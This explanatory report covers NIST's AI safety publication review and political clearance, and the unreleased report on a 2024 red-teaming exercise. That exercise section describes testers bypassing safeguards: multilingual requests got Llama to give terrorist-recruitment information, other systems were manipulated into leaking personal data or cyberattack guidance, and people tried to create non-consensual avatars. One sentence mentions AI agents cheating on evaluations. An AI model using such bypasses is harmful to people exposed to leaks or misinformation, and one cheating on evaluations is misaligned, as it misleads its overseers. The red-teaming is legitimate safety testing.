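# Political clearance and withheld publications of US government AI safety research

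## What does NIST release on AI safety, and who can stop a release?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. A small unit inside it tests artificial intelligence (AI) models and writes guidance on their risks. NIST never released some of that work, including its report on a 2024 red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately tried to make AI systems misbehave. In 2025 new instructions removed "AI safety" and fairness language. In June 2026 the administration stopped the unit from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

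Political clearance means approval of a technical text by political appointees or White House staff, on grounds other than its accuracy or the danger of its contents. A withheld publication is a finished or nearly finished text that the responsible body did not release, whatever the reason. A withheld publication is not in itself evidence of political clearance, because a text can remain unpublished for years without any appointee having read it.

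### NIST and the institute

NIST is a bureau of the Commerce Department with no regulatory powers. Its laboratories develop measurement methods and standards that industry adopts by choice, as NIST's *Summary Report on Scientific Integrity* describes. The NIST Director answers to the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet.

The AI testing unit, "the institute" from here on, has had three names. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) following its 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, which told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with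 "super intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order covers websites, reports and policy documents but does not change any statute or require agencies to alter historical documents.

In 2025 the institute's task changed along with its name. In August 2024 its task was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI systems. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* replaced this with a narrower list. The institute would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", evaluate the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology. Lutnick said that censorship and regulation had for too long operated "under the guise of national security".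 The tasks barely changed in 2026. The list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly word for word the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

Neither change needed a vote in Congress, because the institute exists by executive action. A statute establishes NIST itself, but Transformer reported in 2026 that no law sets out the institute's responsibilities. An administration can rename the institute, rewrite its tasks, replace its director (as happened twice in 2026) or lend its staff to another office. Congress still controls funding and could write the institute's duties into law, as some members have proposed.

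The institute is also small. In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Transformer's figure for 2026 was about $15 million because it included half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It reported that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

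### What the institute and NIST release

Frameworks and guidance are the most formal kind of release. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary 2023 guide for organisations that manage AI risks. A 2024 supplement, AI 600-1, lists twelve categories of risk from generative AI. Later documents in the same family are more technical. AI 800-3 argues for using explicit statistical models to evaluate language models, and AI 800-4 collects findings from workshops and published research. NIST's AI news list also includes "key practices" for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems, which the institute issued under its third name.

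The institute's model assessments describe what a particular AI model can do and what risks it carries. NIST has published several on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered a model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and the institute evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the institute judged GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. It placed the model's overall ability level with GPT-5.2, an American model about six months older, and its ability in cyber operations level with Opus 4.6, about four months older. The results on safeguards and security were mixed. The assessment is dated 8 July 2026, and NIST (2026) posted it on 17 July. Both dates fall after the June halt that Transformer reported, so that halt cannot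 have covered every assessment.

Blog posts are shorter and less formal. One on the institute's research blog deals with AI agents that cheat on their evaluations.

The institute also issues terms to research partners. Outside organisations work with a federal laboratory under a contract called a cooperative research and development agreement (research agreement). The institute has signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit. Partners learn from the terms what the government wants studied, but the terms are not scientific findings, and the government can rewrite them without peer review.

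### Testing agreements with AI companies

Much of what the institute learns comes from companies that voluntarily let it test their models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two such arrangements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the institute to receive its major new models before and after public release. In return, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

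No company has to sign a testing agreement, and Transformer noted that neither federal agencies nor AI developers have any legal duty to act on the institute's findings. Feedback under an agreement goes to the developer, so a test can serve its purpose without producing any public text. Developers publish some results in their own documents. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their mid-2026 models attributed several vulnerabilities to the British institute and none to the American one. The American institute may have found less, the companies may have chosen not to credit it, or it may have asked them not to.

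Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website on testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft and gave no explanation.

### The path of a manuscript

When a scientist at the institute writes a paper on how well current models resist misuse, someone has to decide what kind of communication it is before anyone judges its quality, because the kind determines which rules apply.

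The Commerce Department's Department Administrative Order 219-1, *Public Communications* (2008), governs NIST's public communications. It took effect on 30 April 2008, and a December 2025 copy of the department's *Department Administrative Orders* still lists that version. The order distinguishes a "Fundamental Research Communication" from an "Official Communication". A Fundamental Research Communication deals with the products of basic or applied research of the kind scientists ordinarily publish, and contains nothing proprietary, classified or restricted by statute. A communication that "also includes matters of policy, budget, or management" does not qualify. The author's immediate supervisor decides whether a communication qualifies.

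A statistical paper on how to score models fits the research class easily. A guide that recommends safeguards to companies, or an assessment that ranks Chinese models against American ones, is harder to classify because a supervisor could reasonably decide that it involves policy.

The manuscript then goes through NIST's own technical and editorial review. NIST describes a chain of about five readers: the author's group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a member of the Editorial Review Board who sponsors the paper. The board's chair makes a quick final check. The readers check whether the data support the conclusions, whether the results are accurate within an acceptable uncertainty, and whether the text meets NIST's policy requirements. Authors may not send a manuscript to a publisher without this approval. For manuscripts in NIST's own technical series, the library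 assigns a publication number only after the board has approved the text, according to NIST instructions for authors.

An author can appeal a refusal at this stage. According to NIST's summary report, which dates from about 2011, the board tells the author which changes would win approval. An author who rejects them can argue the matter with the chair and then appeal, through the head of the laboratory, to the NIST Director. A Director who overrules the board must inform it. Some of this may have changed. Fung, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Changes to the Internal Publication Review Policy*, designed a survey to find out how NIST staff understood a recent revision of the review policy, but their abstract does not describe the revision. The detailed rule, NIST Order 1801.00, is on NIST's internal network.

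These written steps fit research manuscripts best. NIST's description of the board's work covers manuscripts on their way to a publisher and does not mention model assessments or blog posts. It also includes a rule that NIST does not evaluate commercial products except under a formal agreement, which seems hard to reconcile with assessments of models from Chinese companies. The older summary extended NIST's publication policies to technical publications "in all media", so the same review may apply to assessments and blog posts, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

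Neither NIST's description of the review nor the Commerce order gives the institute's director a separate step in the review. The director can influence releases by managing the people who write and review the texts, and by using any approval power the NIST Director delegates. By November 2026 the distinction between the two directors mattered little in practice, because the head of NIST was also the institute's acting director, according to AP.

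At the Commerce Department, how a paper is categorized matters most. If it is a research communication, the head of the bureau (at NIST, the Director) or a designee decides whether to approve it, and the order forbids them to base that decision on the "policy, budget, or management implications of the research". The department's public affairs staff cannot veto it. A Commerce Department question-and-answer sheet on the order confirmed that researchers are encouraged, but not required, to coordinate such work with public affairs staff.

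Official communications get much less protection. Anything intended for the media needs approval from both the head of the bureau and a public affairs office. Other official texts need only the bureau head's approval, unless the subject is controversial or likely to draw heightened media interest, in which case they should also go to public affairs. Texts on AI safety will often meet that test. The Office of Public Affairs, part of the Secretary's office, decides on nationwide releases. Its staff may help with the presentation, style and logistics of scientific material but may not alter the substance. The order contains no matching ban on refusing an official communication for policy reasons, so a text can still be blocked even if public affairs staff may not change its substance.

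Appeals follow the same division. A researcher whose paper is rejected can appeal to the bureau's senior career employee, while the last appeal for an official communication lies with the Deputy Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee. The advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility criticised this division in general terms in its *Open Science Petition* (2010), calling the order's protection for research a limited "carve-out". The criticism seems fair for NIST's AI work, because so many of the texts that matter to the public mix findings with recommendations.

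Neither the Commerce order nor NIST's published account of its review gives the White House a role in approving releases. The White House can still influence texts through written orders, as Executive Order 14434 did with vocabulary. Any clearance of individual manuscripts would be informal, and the evidence on informal ties comes mostly from unnamed officials. Two former government officials told AP that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters item carried by CNA, relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior institute officials would move to the White House. The Information's source, a White House official, attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Neither account describes White House staff approving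 or blocking a particular text.

### Three grounds for holding a text back

Quality is the ordinary reason to stop a release. NIST's standards for the information it publishes are based on utility, objectivity and integrity. Under a long-standing NIST policy, a measurement result is complete only with a quantitative statement of its uncertainty. A reviewer who returned a paper because it gave a model's test score without a margin of error would be acting on quality grounds, and the author could fix the problem by adding one.

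The second ground is hazard. A hazard review checks whether publishing a finding would help someone cause harm. For example, a paper might print the exact prompts that got a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon. The natural remedy would be to cut the prompts and publish the rest. This ground has a thinner written basis. The Commerce order does not authorise the release of classified or legally restricted information, but a dangerous finding may be neither. NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024), its order against improper interference in research, requires "responsible communication of scientific information" but does not define the phrase.

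The third ground for withholding a paper is politics, for example if an appointee held back an accurate and harmless paper on biased AI outputs because the administration had turned against the subject. NIST's integrity order forbids suppressing findings for political purposes, and a later section covers whether that rule has any force. The order also accepts that appointees have legitimate obligations in setting research priorities. They may therefore decline to start a study of biased outputs, but they may not suppress the finished study for political reasons. A study that loses its staff halfway through falls somewhere between these two cases.

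Outsiders often cannot tell whether a statistical error, a security worry or an objection from an appointee has delayed or blocked a NIST release. NIST reviews manuscripts in a system behind its firewall, and the Commerce order entitles only the employee, on request, to the reason for a refusal. The public tends to get a stock phrase. When NIST missed its own date for a major revision of its security and privacy controls, Inside Cybersecurity's *NIST delays release of landmark update to privacy, security guides* could report only that the document was "undergoing internal review" and would appear "in the very near future".

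Timing is only weak evidence that a publication was held back. The nine days between the date on the GLM-5.2 assessment and its posting look routine. NIST's older summary gives a rough benchmark for longer gaps. In work for other organisations, a senior laboratory manager had to approve any agreement to delay publication more than three months past the end of the technical work. A longer delay is a reason to ask questions, but it does not show the reason for it.

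The reasons for withholding a paper can also be hard to tell apart. An official with a political objection can ask for another technical review, and colleagues may assume that a scientist's sound technical objection is political. The institute may also owe confidentiality to a developer whose model it tested, which adds another possible reason. People inside the review chain are best placed to know why a paper was held, but each usually sees only one step. An official who watched a paper stall can confirm the delay but may be guessing about the motive.

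## What did the 2024 red-teaming exercise test and find?

Humane Intelligence, an AI ethics non-profit, organised the exercise in two stages. In September and October 2024, several hundred volunteers attacked AI applications online as part of a NIST programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The best scorers then met in Arlington, Virginia, in late October and attacked products that four companies had offered for testing. NIST published a report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025 but never released the report on the Arlington event, for reasons that remain disputed.

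Much more is public about the online pilot than about the Arlington event, because NIST has released the pilot's instructions, questionnaires and example scores. Accounts of the Arlington event come from a short paper by the organisers, one of the companies tested, a participant's blog and press coverage of the unreleased report.

### The online pilot

In August 2024 Axios carried the call for volunteers, who had until 9 September to sign up (*Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI*, 2024). Volunteers only had to be US residents aged 18 or over, and the organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own paper, puts enrolment at 457 but does not give the number who completed a session. Synthesia, a video company whose product the testers attacked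 in Arlington, wrote of about 500 participants, and *Red Teaming 2*, a blog post by one of the testers, gives more than 500.

NIST tests applications at three levels under ARIA, which it introduced to the volunteers in *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers*. Model testing uses a fixed list of prompts to check that an application does what its developer claims. Red teaming comes next, followed by field testing, in which people use the application as they normally would and NIST studies how it affects them. NIST's report on the pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), counted seven applications from five organisations. Kennedy and colleagues say the red teamers targeted three language models. The two counts can both be right, since several applications can run on the same model.

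The red teamers worked through three scenarios. The full text of the pilot report, NIST (2025), explains what each one stood for:

- **TV Spoilers.** Testers tried to make an application give away the plot of a television series. The spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information.
- **Meal Planner.** Testers tried to get food suggestions that broke a user's dietary restrictions, such as a recipe containing an allergen. This stood in for the risks of personalised AI, including harmful bias.
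- **Pathfinder.** Testers tried to make a travel assistant state false information with confidence, such as an invented landmark or an impossible route. This stood in for the general habit of stating falsehoods as fact.

The stand-ins let members of the public practise extracting a secret without anyone handling a real one. They also make the results less informative about real hazards, because a developer may train a model hard against revealing weapons information but not train it at all against revealing how a television series ends.

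NIST defined a guardrail as a rule about what an application may share and what it must withhold. An application could break the rule by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content. For example, a television assistant failed if it gave away an ending or refused to name an actor's other shows.

After each scenario, NIST asked the red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort they had needed and whether it was obvious when an attack had succeeded. NIST's *Evaluation Plan* also called for trained assessors to judge the conversations.

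Assessors could not always tell whether an application had broken a guardrail. NIST collected 508 conversations from all three levels of testing, and four assessors gave 964 answers to that question. They answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. In the other 223 cases, the question did not apply because of the assessor's answer to an earlier one. Where it did apply, the assessors could not decide about 15% of the time. These figures cover ordinary use and fixed prompts as well as attacks, so they do not show how often the red teamers succeeded.

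NIST combined the answers into a score from 0 to 10 called the Contextual Robustness Index, on which a higher number means more risk. The example scores in the pilot report fit the following procedure. The score for each level of testing is the average of the assessors' mean answer and the testers' median answer. Model testing has no human testers, so its score comes from the assessors alone. The application's overall score is the highest of the three level scores.

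For one travel application, the red-teaming score was 2.88, the average of 3.52 from the assessors' answers and 2.24 from the testers'. Field testing (2.36) and model testing (0.72) scored lower, so the overall score was also 2.88. A meal planner scored 3.39 for red teaming but 6.30 on the fixed prompts, and its overall score was 6.30. NIST warns that scores for different applications and tasks are not comparable. Within the meal planner's own results, though, the fixed prompts exposed more risk than human attackers did, so by this measure red teaming does not always find the worst behaviour.

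Kennedy and colleagues describe the online stage as a capture-the-flag contest, a computer security format in which contestants score by completing attacks. The stage ran until 9 October, according to an earlier post on the participant's blog, *Red Teaming*. The organisers invited the 30 highest scorers to Arlington. They have not explained how they awarded points, so outsiders cannot tell whether the contest favoured skill, persistence or the number of attempts.

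### The Arlington event

The event took place at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS), which ran from 24 to 26 October 2024. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the testers were to find weaknesses in each product and in its developer's security, and to judge how useful AI 600-1 was as a framework for evaluating generative AI. NIST had published AI 600-1 three months earlier.

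Companies applied to have their products tested, and the organisers chose among them. According to Axios, they wanted workplace productivity tools, such as software for coding or process automation, from companies that would accept testing for a variety of problems. Synthesia and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, an article based on reporting by WIRED, name the same four participants:

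- **Llama** is Meta's family of language models, which generate text in reply to a prompt. Meta lets others download and run them.
- **Anote** offers what The Decoder calls an AI modelling platform. Kennedy and colleagues mention that one of the products answered questions about documents through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and passes them to a language model. They do not name the company, but Anote's platform is the likeliest match.
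- **Robust Intelligence**, a security company that is now part of Cisco, supplied a protective filter. A filter of this kind checks the text going into and out of another company's model and blocks what it judges harmful.
- **Synthesia** turns written scripts into videos with computer-generated presenters, called avatars. A customer can use a stock avatar or make one from a recording of a real person.

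A successful attack meant something different for each product. With Llama, a tester had to get the model to produce something harmful. With the filter, the tester had to get harmful text past a separate checking system. Synthesia's customers also had to get past human moderators. Comparing the number of successful attacks on each product would therefore not show which company had done better work.

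Sources disagree on how many people attended. Kennedy and colleagues say that the organisers selected the testers from the 30 highest scorers in the pilot, Synthesia counted 30 testers, and *Red Teaming 2* says that the top 30 received invitations. The Decoder gives around 40 AI researchers, which may include organisers or company staff, since it also reports that company representatives were present. The group was unusually mixed for a security event, and the participant, who has a doctorate in the humanities, found that ordinary language was often enough to get round a safeguard.

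Sources also disagree about the government's role. The Decoder describes the event as part of ARIA, and Synthesia called it a test by NIST in collaboration with Humane Intelligence. Kennedy and colleagues treat it as a separate event that followed the pilot, and attribute it to Humane Intelligence and "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". They do not explain why they don't name the partner. In August 2024, Axios had named NIST as a partner in a competition that would end in Arlington, and the organisers thank "our colleagues at NIST" at the end of their paper.

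In Arlington, the testers split into two teams and used a testing interface. The organisers asked them to draw out harmful outputs or behaviour in six risk categories, and then to assess how well the categories worked for each product.

### The twelve categories of AI 600-1

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST AI 600-1; Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve risks that are unique to generative AI or that it makes worse.

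| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information or capabilities | Easier access to information or design skills for such weapons |
| Confabulation | Confident false statements, often called hallucinations |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, radicalising material, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal and other sensitive data |
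| Environmental impacts | The heavy use of computing resources to train and run models |
| Harmful bias and homogenisation | Output that reinforces prejudice, works worse for some groups or languages, or becomes too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | Trouble in how people relate to a system, including overreliance, emotional attachment and excessive distrust |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, or that helps someone spread falsehoods at scale |
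| Information security | Help for cyberattackers, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Use of protected material without permission, in training or in output |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who did not consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data and components that nobody can properly trace or check |

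The categories are of different kinds. Some, such as obscene content, are types of output. Confabulation is a type of error that can occur on any subject. Human-AI configuration concerns the person as much as the machine, and value chain and component integration concerns how a developer put the product together. Even the weapons category depends on more than the output. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) explains that NIST acknowledges much of the relevant information is already public, but is concerned that a language model could help people without scientific training analyse it or put it together.

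This variety suits a guide for managers, who have to consider electricity and suppliers as well as harmful text, but it is less suited to red teaming. A tester typing questions into a chat window cannot show that a model uses too much energy or examine its supply chain. That may explain why the organisers used only six of the twelve categories, though they did not publish the list or their reasons. Synthesia's account confirms two of the six, human-AI configuration and information integrity. The Decoder's examples of misuse include leaks of private data, which suggests that data privacy was another.

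### The 139 findings

The Decoder reported that the testers found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. They got Llama to give information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian or one of three Indian languages. They manipulated other systems into disclosing personal data or giving guidance for cyberattacks.

Neither The Decoder's article nor the organisers' paper defines what counted as one finding. The figure of 139 could refer to distinct techniques or to successful attempts, some of which used the same technique on different subjects. If a tester made the same request in four languages, that could count as one finding or four. "New" is also ambiguous, since a technique can be new to a company but already known to security researchers. Synthesia wrote that Humane Intelligence had developed a method for evaluating "qualitative findings", which suggests that the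 organisers relied on judgement and written descriptions, and perhaps not on a numerical index like the one NIST used for the pilot.

No published source breaks down the 139 by product or risk category. The closest is Synthesia's account of its own results, written by its head of security, Martin Tschammer. It is the most detailed account of the event, but the company had an obvious interest in a good result.

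Synthesia's test had two parts. In the first, the testers tried to create avatars of people who had not consented, including celebrities and politicians. Some worked in pairs, with one person supplying the face and the other the voice, and some fed stock footage of other people into the webcam check. Synthesia counted more than 40 attempts and reported blocking every one that lacked consent. In the second part, the testers wrote scripts designed to break six of the company's content policies, on subjects such as violence, fraud and medical advice. Synthesia counted more than 75 attempts and reported that one succeeded, producing a video with a misleading claim about sunlight and cancer.

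If the unreleased report counted failures as Synthesia did, nearly all of the 139 findings came from the other three products. The participant's post gives some reason to doubt this, because it says the testers worked together to "exploit" four systems and includes video avatar generation among the kinds of product involved. The two accounts may use different tests of success. Synthesia looked at whether a harmful video could reach the final stage of publication, after both software and human moderators had checked it. A tester might well have recorded a success after getting a script past the software, even if a moderator then stopped the video.

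Synthesia is also the only company that published both the number of attempts and the number of failures, but its numbers are too small to support a strong claim. Even if all 40 avatar attempts were independent and none succeeded, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. The success rates for the other three products can't be estimated without the number of attempts. A total of 139 successes would be alarming after 200 attempts but much less so after 20,000.

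### What the testers made of the categories

According to The Decoder, the unreleased report found some AI 600-1 categories too vaguely defined to be useful in practice. The Decoder does not name those categories.

In its account, Synthesia placed the attempts to make avatars without consent under human-AI configuration, which it described as covering "misconfigurations and poor interactions" between a system and a person. NIST's definition instead concerns people who trust a system too much or too little, treat it as if it were human or become emotionally entangled with it. Making a fake video of a politician involves none of these. Information integrity would fit better, because it includes deliberate deception, and so might data privacy, because the maker uses someone's face and voice without permission. It is unclear whether Synthesia or the organisers chose the label. Either way, people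 who had prepared for months put a central part of the test in a category that hardly covers it, which suggests that the name and definition of human-AI configuration do not guide users well.

Overlap between categories causes a separate problem, which the video that Synthesia missed can illustrate. (The video is real, but the analysis here is an illustration and does not come from the unreleased report.) A tester used ChatGPT to write an authoritative-sounding script on a doubtful medical idea, and one of Synthesia's avatars then presented it. At least three categories could apply:

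- **Confabulation**, because a language model stated something false with confidence. Synthesia itself blamed the chatbot's tendency to hallucinate.
- **Information integrity**, because the result was a polished piece of medical misinformation ready for distribution. Synthesia had put all its script tests in this category.
- **Human-AI configuration**, because viewers might trust the claim more when a lifelike presenter delivers it.

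The choice of category affects who has to fix the problem. If the failure is confabulation, the fix is mainly up to the developer of the chatbot, which was not one of the products tested. If it is a failure of information integrity, Synthesia's moderators should have caught the video. If it is a problem of human-AI configuration, the video might need a clearer notice that the presenter is artificial.

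Intent makes the choice even harder. The tester asked for an argument in favour of the idea, so the chatbot was partly following instructions, which looks less like confabulation than Synthesia suggested. An ordinary user who believed the idea could have made the same request in good faith and received an identical video, which one observer might call deliberate disinformation and another an honest mistake.

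The number of findings also depends on whether a scorer assigns one category or several to each failure. The same failure may be recorded as one finding or three, so two teams that made different choices would report different totals for the same product, and a table of findings by category would partly reflect the scorers' habits. Clearer definitions would reduce this problem but not remove it, because one failure can involve several risks. The organisers would also have needed a rule, such as choosing one main category and noting the others.

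It is hard to judge how much weight the criticism deserves. The organisers had expected something like it. Kennedy and colleagues wrote that they designed the exercise partly in response to a common complaint that popular lists of AI risks are too general to apply without adapting them to the place where a system will be used, and they cited earlier work that Kennedy had co-written. But they were not hostile to AI 600-1, and Reva Schwartz, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote the organisers' paper. The complaint also seems reasonable, given how differently the twelve categories work. But The Decoder gives the criticism a single sentence and does not report how many testers agreed or how strongly.

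### Limits of the results

The most serious limit is the choice of systems. Four companies volunteered, and a company that expects to do badly has little reason to volunteer. The organisers also looked for office software, which excludes most home uses of chatbots. Of the four companies, only Meta was a major developer of general-purpose models, so the findings provide little evidence about the models of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

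The testers were not a representative sample either. The organisers chose them because they had scored well at breaking applications, which makes sense for finding weaknesses but does not show how often ordinary users run into them. Thirty people working for a few days will also miss attacks that a determined group could find over months. Kennedy and colleagues argue that a public exercise brings in a wider range of people than a company's own team, and the successful attacks on Llama in several languages give this some support. They call the Arlington results "scientifically significant" but do not report them, so readers cannot test the claim.

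The exercise's age matters more for some findings than for others. The products date from October 2024, and developers have had two years to fix the problems the testers showed them. Synthesia said it had passed the missed video to its engineers and moderators. Most of the specific attacks are probably no longer useful to attackers or to anyone judging today's systems.

The broader weaknesses may have lasted longer. Safeguards that work in English but fail in Gujarati point to a gap in training and testing, which a developer can't close by blocking one request. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority studied related problems in an exercise on bias covering nine countries and their languages. Kennedy and colleagues report that it produced data for building new tests, which the Singapore government is pursuing. The American pilot also has a follow-up,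 a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations that NIST lists with a date of September 2026. The criticism of AI 600-1 depends least on the age of the products, because it concerns the wording of a guide that organisations can apply to any generative AI system.

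## Why was the report on that exercise never published?

Unnamed people told WIRED that officials held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If this is true, officials decided in the last weeks of the Biden administration, before any Trump appointee could have ordered it. No public document confirms this account. The account also does not explain why NIST still has not released the report two years after the exercise.

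### From the exercise to WIRED's article

The Arlington event ended on 26 October 2024, ten days before the presidential election. NIST continued its public work on ARIA for a while. Its overview of the programme listed a workshop in Washington on 12 November, a second phase of the pilot in December and a first full evaluation in spring 2025. The workshop went ahead, and NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page still has a recording of it. The page also lists the programme's plans and guides, but no report on Arlington.

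One of the Arlington testers, the blogger with the humanities doctorate, complained in *unofficial publication* (2025) that "the report we wrote" on the vulnerabilities they found and the attacks they used had never appeared. The blogger adds that it was January 2025 and tells readers to "draw your own conclusions". This is first-hand evidence that the testers wrote a report and that at least one of them expected it to be published. It is weaker evidence about the decision not to publish, because the blogger mentions no conversation with the officials who made it. January could be when the testers finished the report, when NIST was due to release it, or when they learned that NIST would not release it.

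Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and WIRED published its article that August. According to The Decoder, WIRED spoke to several people familiar with the matter, including a former NIST staff member, and to at least one participant who did not want to be named. WIRED also reported that officials had held back several NIST documents on AI, including this report. NIST and the Commerce Department gave WIRED no explanation.

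### Caution before the change of government

Fear of a clash is the only explanation that comes from more than one source. But readers cannot tell how many people gave it, whether any of them took part in the decision, or whether some had only heard it from others.

Officials did have grounds for caution. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and NIST's FAQ said that ARIA partially addressed an assignment in section 4.1 of that order. Fortune (2025) reported that rescinding the order was one of Trump's first acts on returning to office. A report released in mid-January would have reached new leaders just as they cancelled the order that the programme partly served.

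The Decoder's account does not identify who decided to withhold the report, or at which agency, so it is unclear whether this was a case of political clearance. It would be one if a Biden appointee stopped the report, but not if career managers held it back because they guessed how the next administration would react, since no appointee would have refused it.

NIST kept publishing on AI risk during the transition. Its *ARIA Design Document*, which explains the programme's methods, has 20 December in its file name, and later NIST references date it to 2024. In January 2025 NIST released a second public draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on the misuse of powerful models, so any caution was selective. The Arlington report may have looked riskier than these documents because, unlike them, it described working attacks on commercial products.

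The explanation is also weaker for the period after 20 January. The new leaders could have released the report themselves, and it supported some of their aims. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for this kind of red teaming and ordered a revision of NIST's risk framework, and the testers had found some categories in AI 600-1 too vague to use. Perhaps nobody offered the report to the new leaders, or perhaps its other contents put them off.

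### "Even under" Biden

The former NIST staff member told WIRED that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. A former employee was better placed than a participant to know how papers moved through the agency. Still, this is one person's account, and The Decoder gives no example of a blocked paper or explanation of who or what caused the difficulty.

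The staff member's comparison may refer to pressure from political appointees, from industry or both. Political officials have interfered with government climate research, but it was mostly companies that hid the evidence on tobacco.

NIST's record under Biden partly contradicts the claim. NIST published a guide, AI 600-1, in July 2024 and the ARIA evaluation plan later that year, but the complaint may have been about papers with results. If the complaint is accurate, the election made an existing problem worse, and a different result in November 2024 would not have guaranteed publication.

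### Diversity, weapons and technology companies

One anonymous participant suspected that officials suppressed the report because of political resistance to diversity, equity and inclusion. The Decoder presents this as a suspicion and does not report that the participant had inside knowledge. The written instructions against such language came in 2025, after the reported decision, so this resistance could have influenced officials in January 2025 only if they expected it. It better explains why the report has remained unpublished since then.

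The report on the online pilot, which Amironesei and colleagues published in November 2025, still described the meal-planning task as standing in for risks "such as harmful bias", so that subject alone did not block a release. But the 2024 programme overview showed an index with four branches: validity and reliability, safety, fairness and the management of harmful bias, and accessibility and inclusion. The example scores that NIST published in 2025 cover only validity and reliability, which suggests a narrower scope.

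NIST's choice to measure validity could be a retreat from fairness or a practical decision. Conversations about television plots and travel routes provide little evidence on fairness, and NIST presented the work as a pilot. NIST did not match its questions to the quality it wanted to measure until after the testing, so it could have chosen validity before or after the change of government.

The Decoder also mentions an unattributed theory that the government had shifted its attention to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. That shift did happen, and it began under Biden. In November 2024 NIST announced a taskforce, chaired by the institute, that included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. Its work was to include joint red-teaming exercises and assessments of national security risks.

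A change of priorities can explain why an agency stops starting studies of a certain kind, but it is a poor explanation for withholding one already written, since releasing it would have taken little further work. The institute also continued to support red teaming. It later published CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, on a contest it ran with partners including Gray Swan, an AI security company. However, that contest dealt with security, while the Arlington event also covered misinformation and people's relationships with AI systems.

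The last political theory in WIRED's article is that the government withheld the report because it wanted closer relations with large technology companies. Meta had the most to lose, since the testers got its Llama model to give information about joining terrorist groups. Yet the four companies had volunteered, their staff attended, and Synthesia published its own results. NIST could also have protected the companies' reputations more easily by disguising their products. Its pilot report gives example scores for applications labelled only A, B and C, and the Arlington products could have been labelled the same way, although readers might have recognised an avatar generator. No published account describes a company asking for the report to be held back, which makes this the weakest of the political explanations.

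### Ordinary delay

NIST is often slow to publish, and several comparable texts took many months. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a separate NIST test of systems that generate text. NIST's *Search Publications by* page for Razvan Amironesei, a co-author of the ARIA pilot report, lists the dates of the two later ARIA texts.

| Text | Period of the work | Release |
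|---|---|---|
| ARIA design document | 2024 | December 2024, judging by its file name |
| Results of the 2024 generative AI pilot (AI 700-1) | 2024 | 25 June 2025 |
| Report on the ARIA pilot (AI 700-2) | Autumn 2024 | 13 November 2025 |
| ARIA planning manual | After the pilot | 18 September 2026 |
| Report on the Arlington event | October 2024 | None |

NIST took 13 months to publish on the online pilot, which had finished two weeks before the Arlington exercise. By that standard, it was normal that no report on Arlington had come out when Trump took office on 20 January 2025, 86 days after the event.

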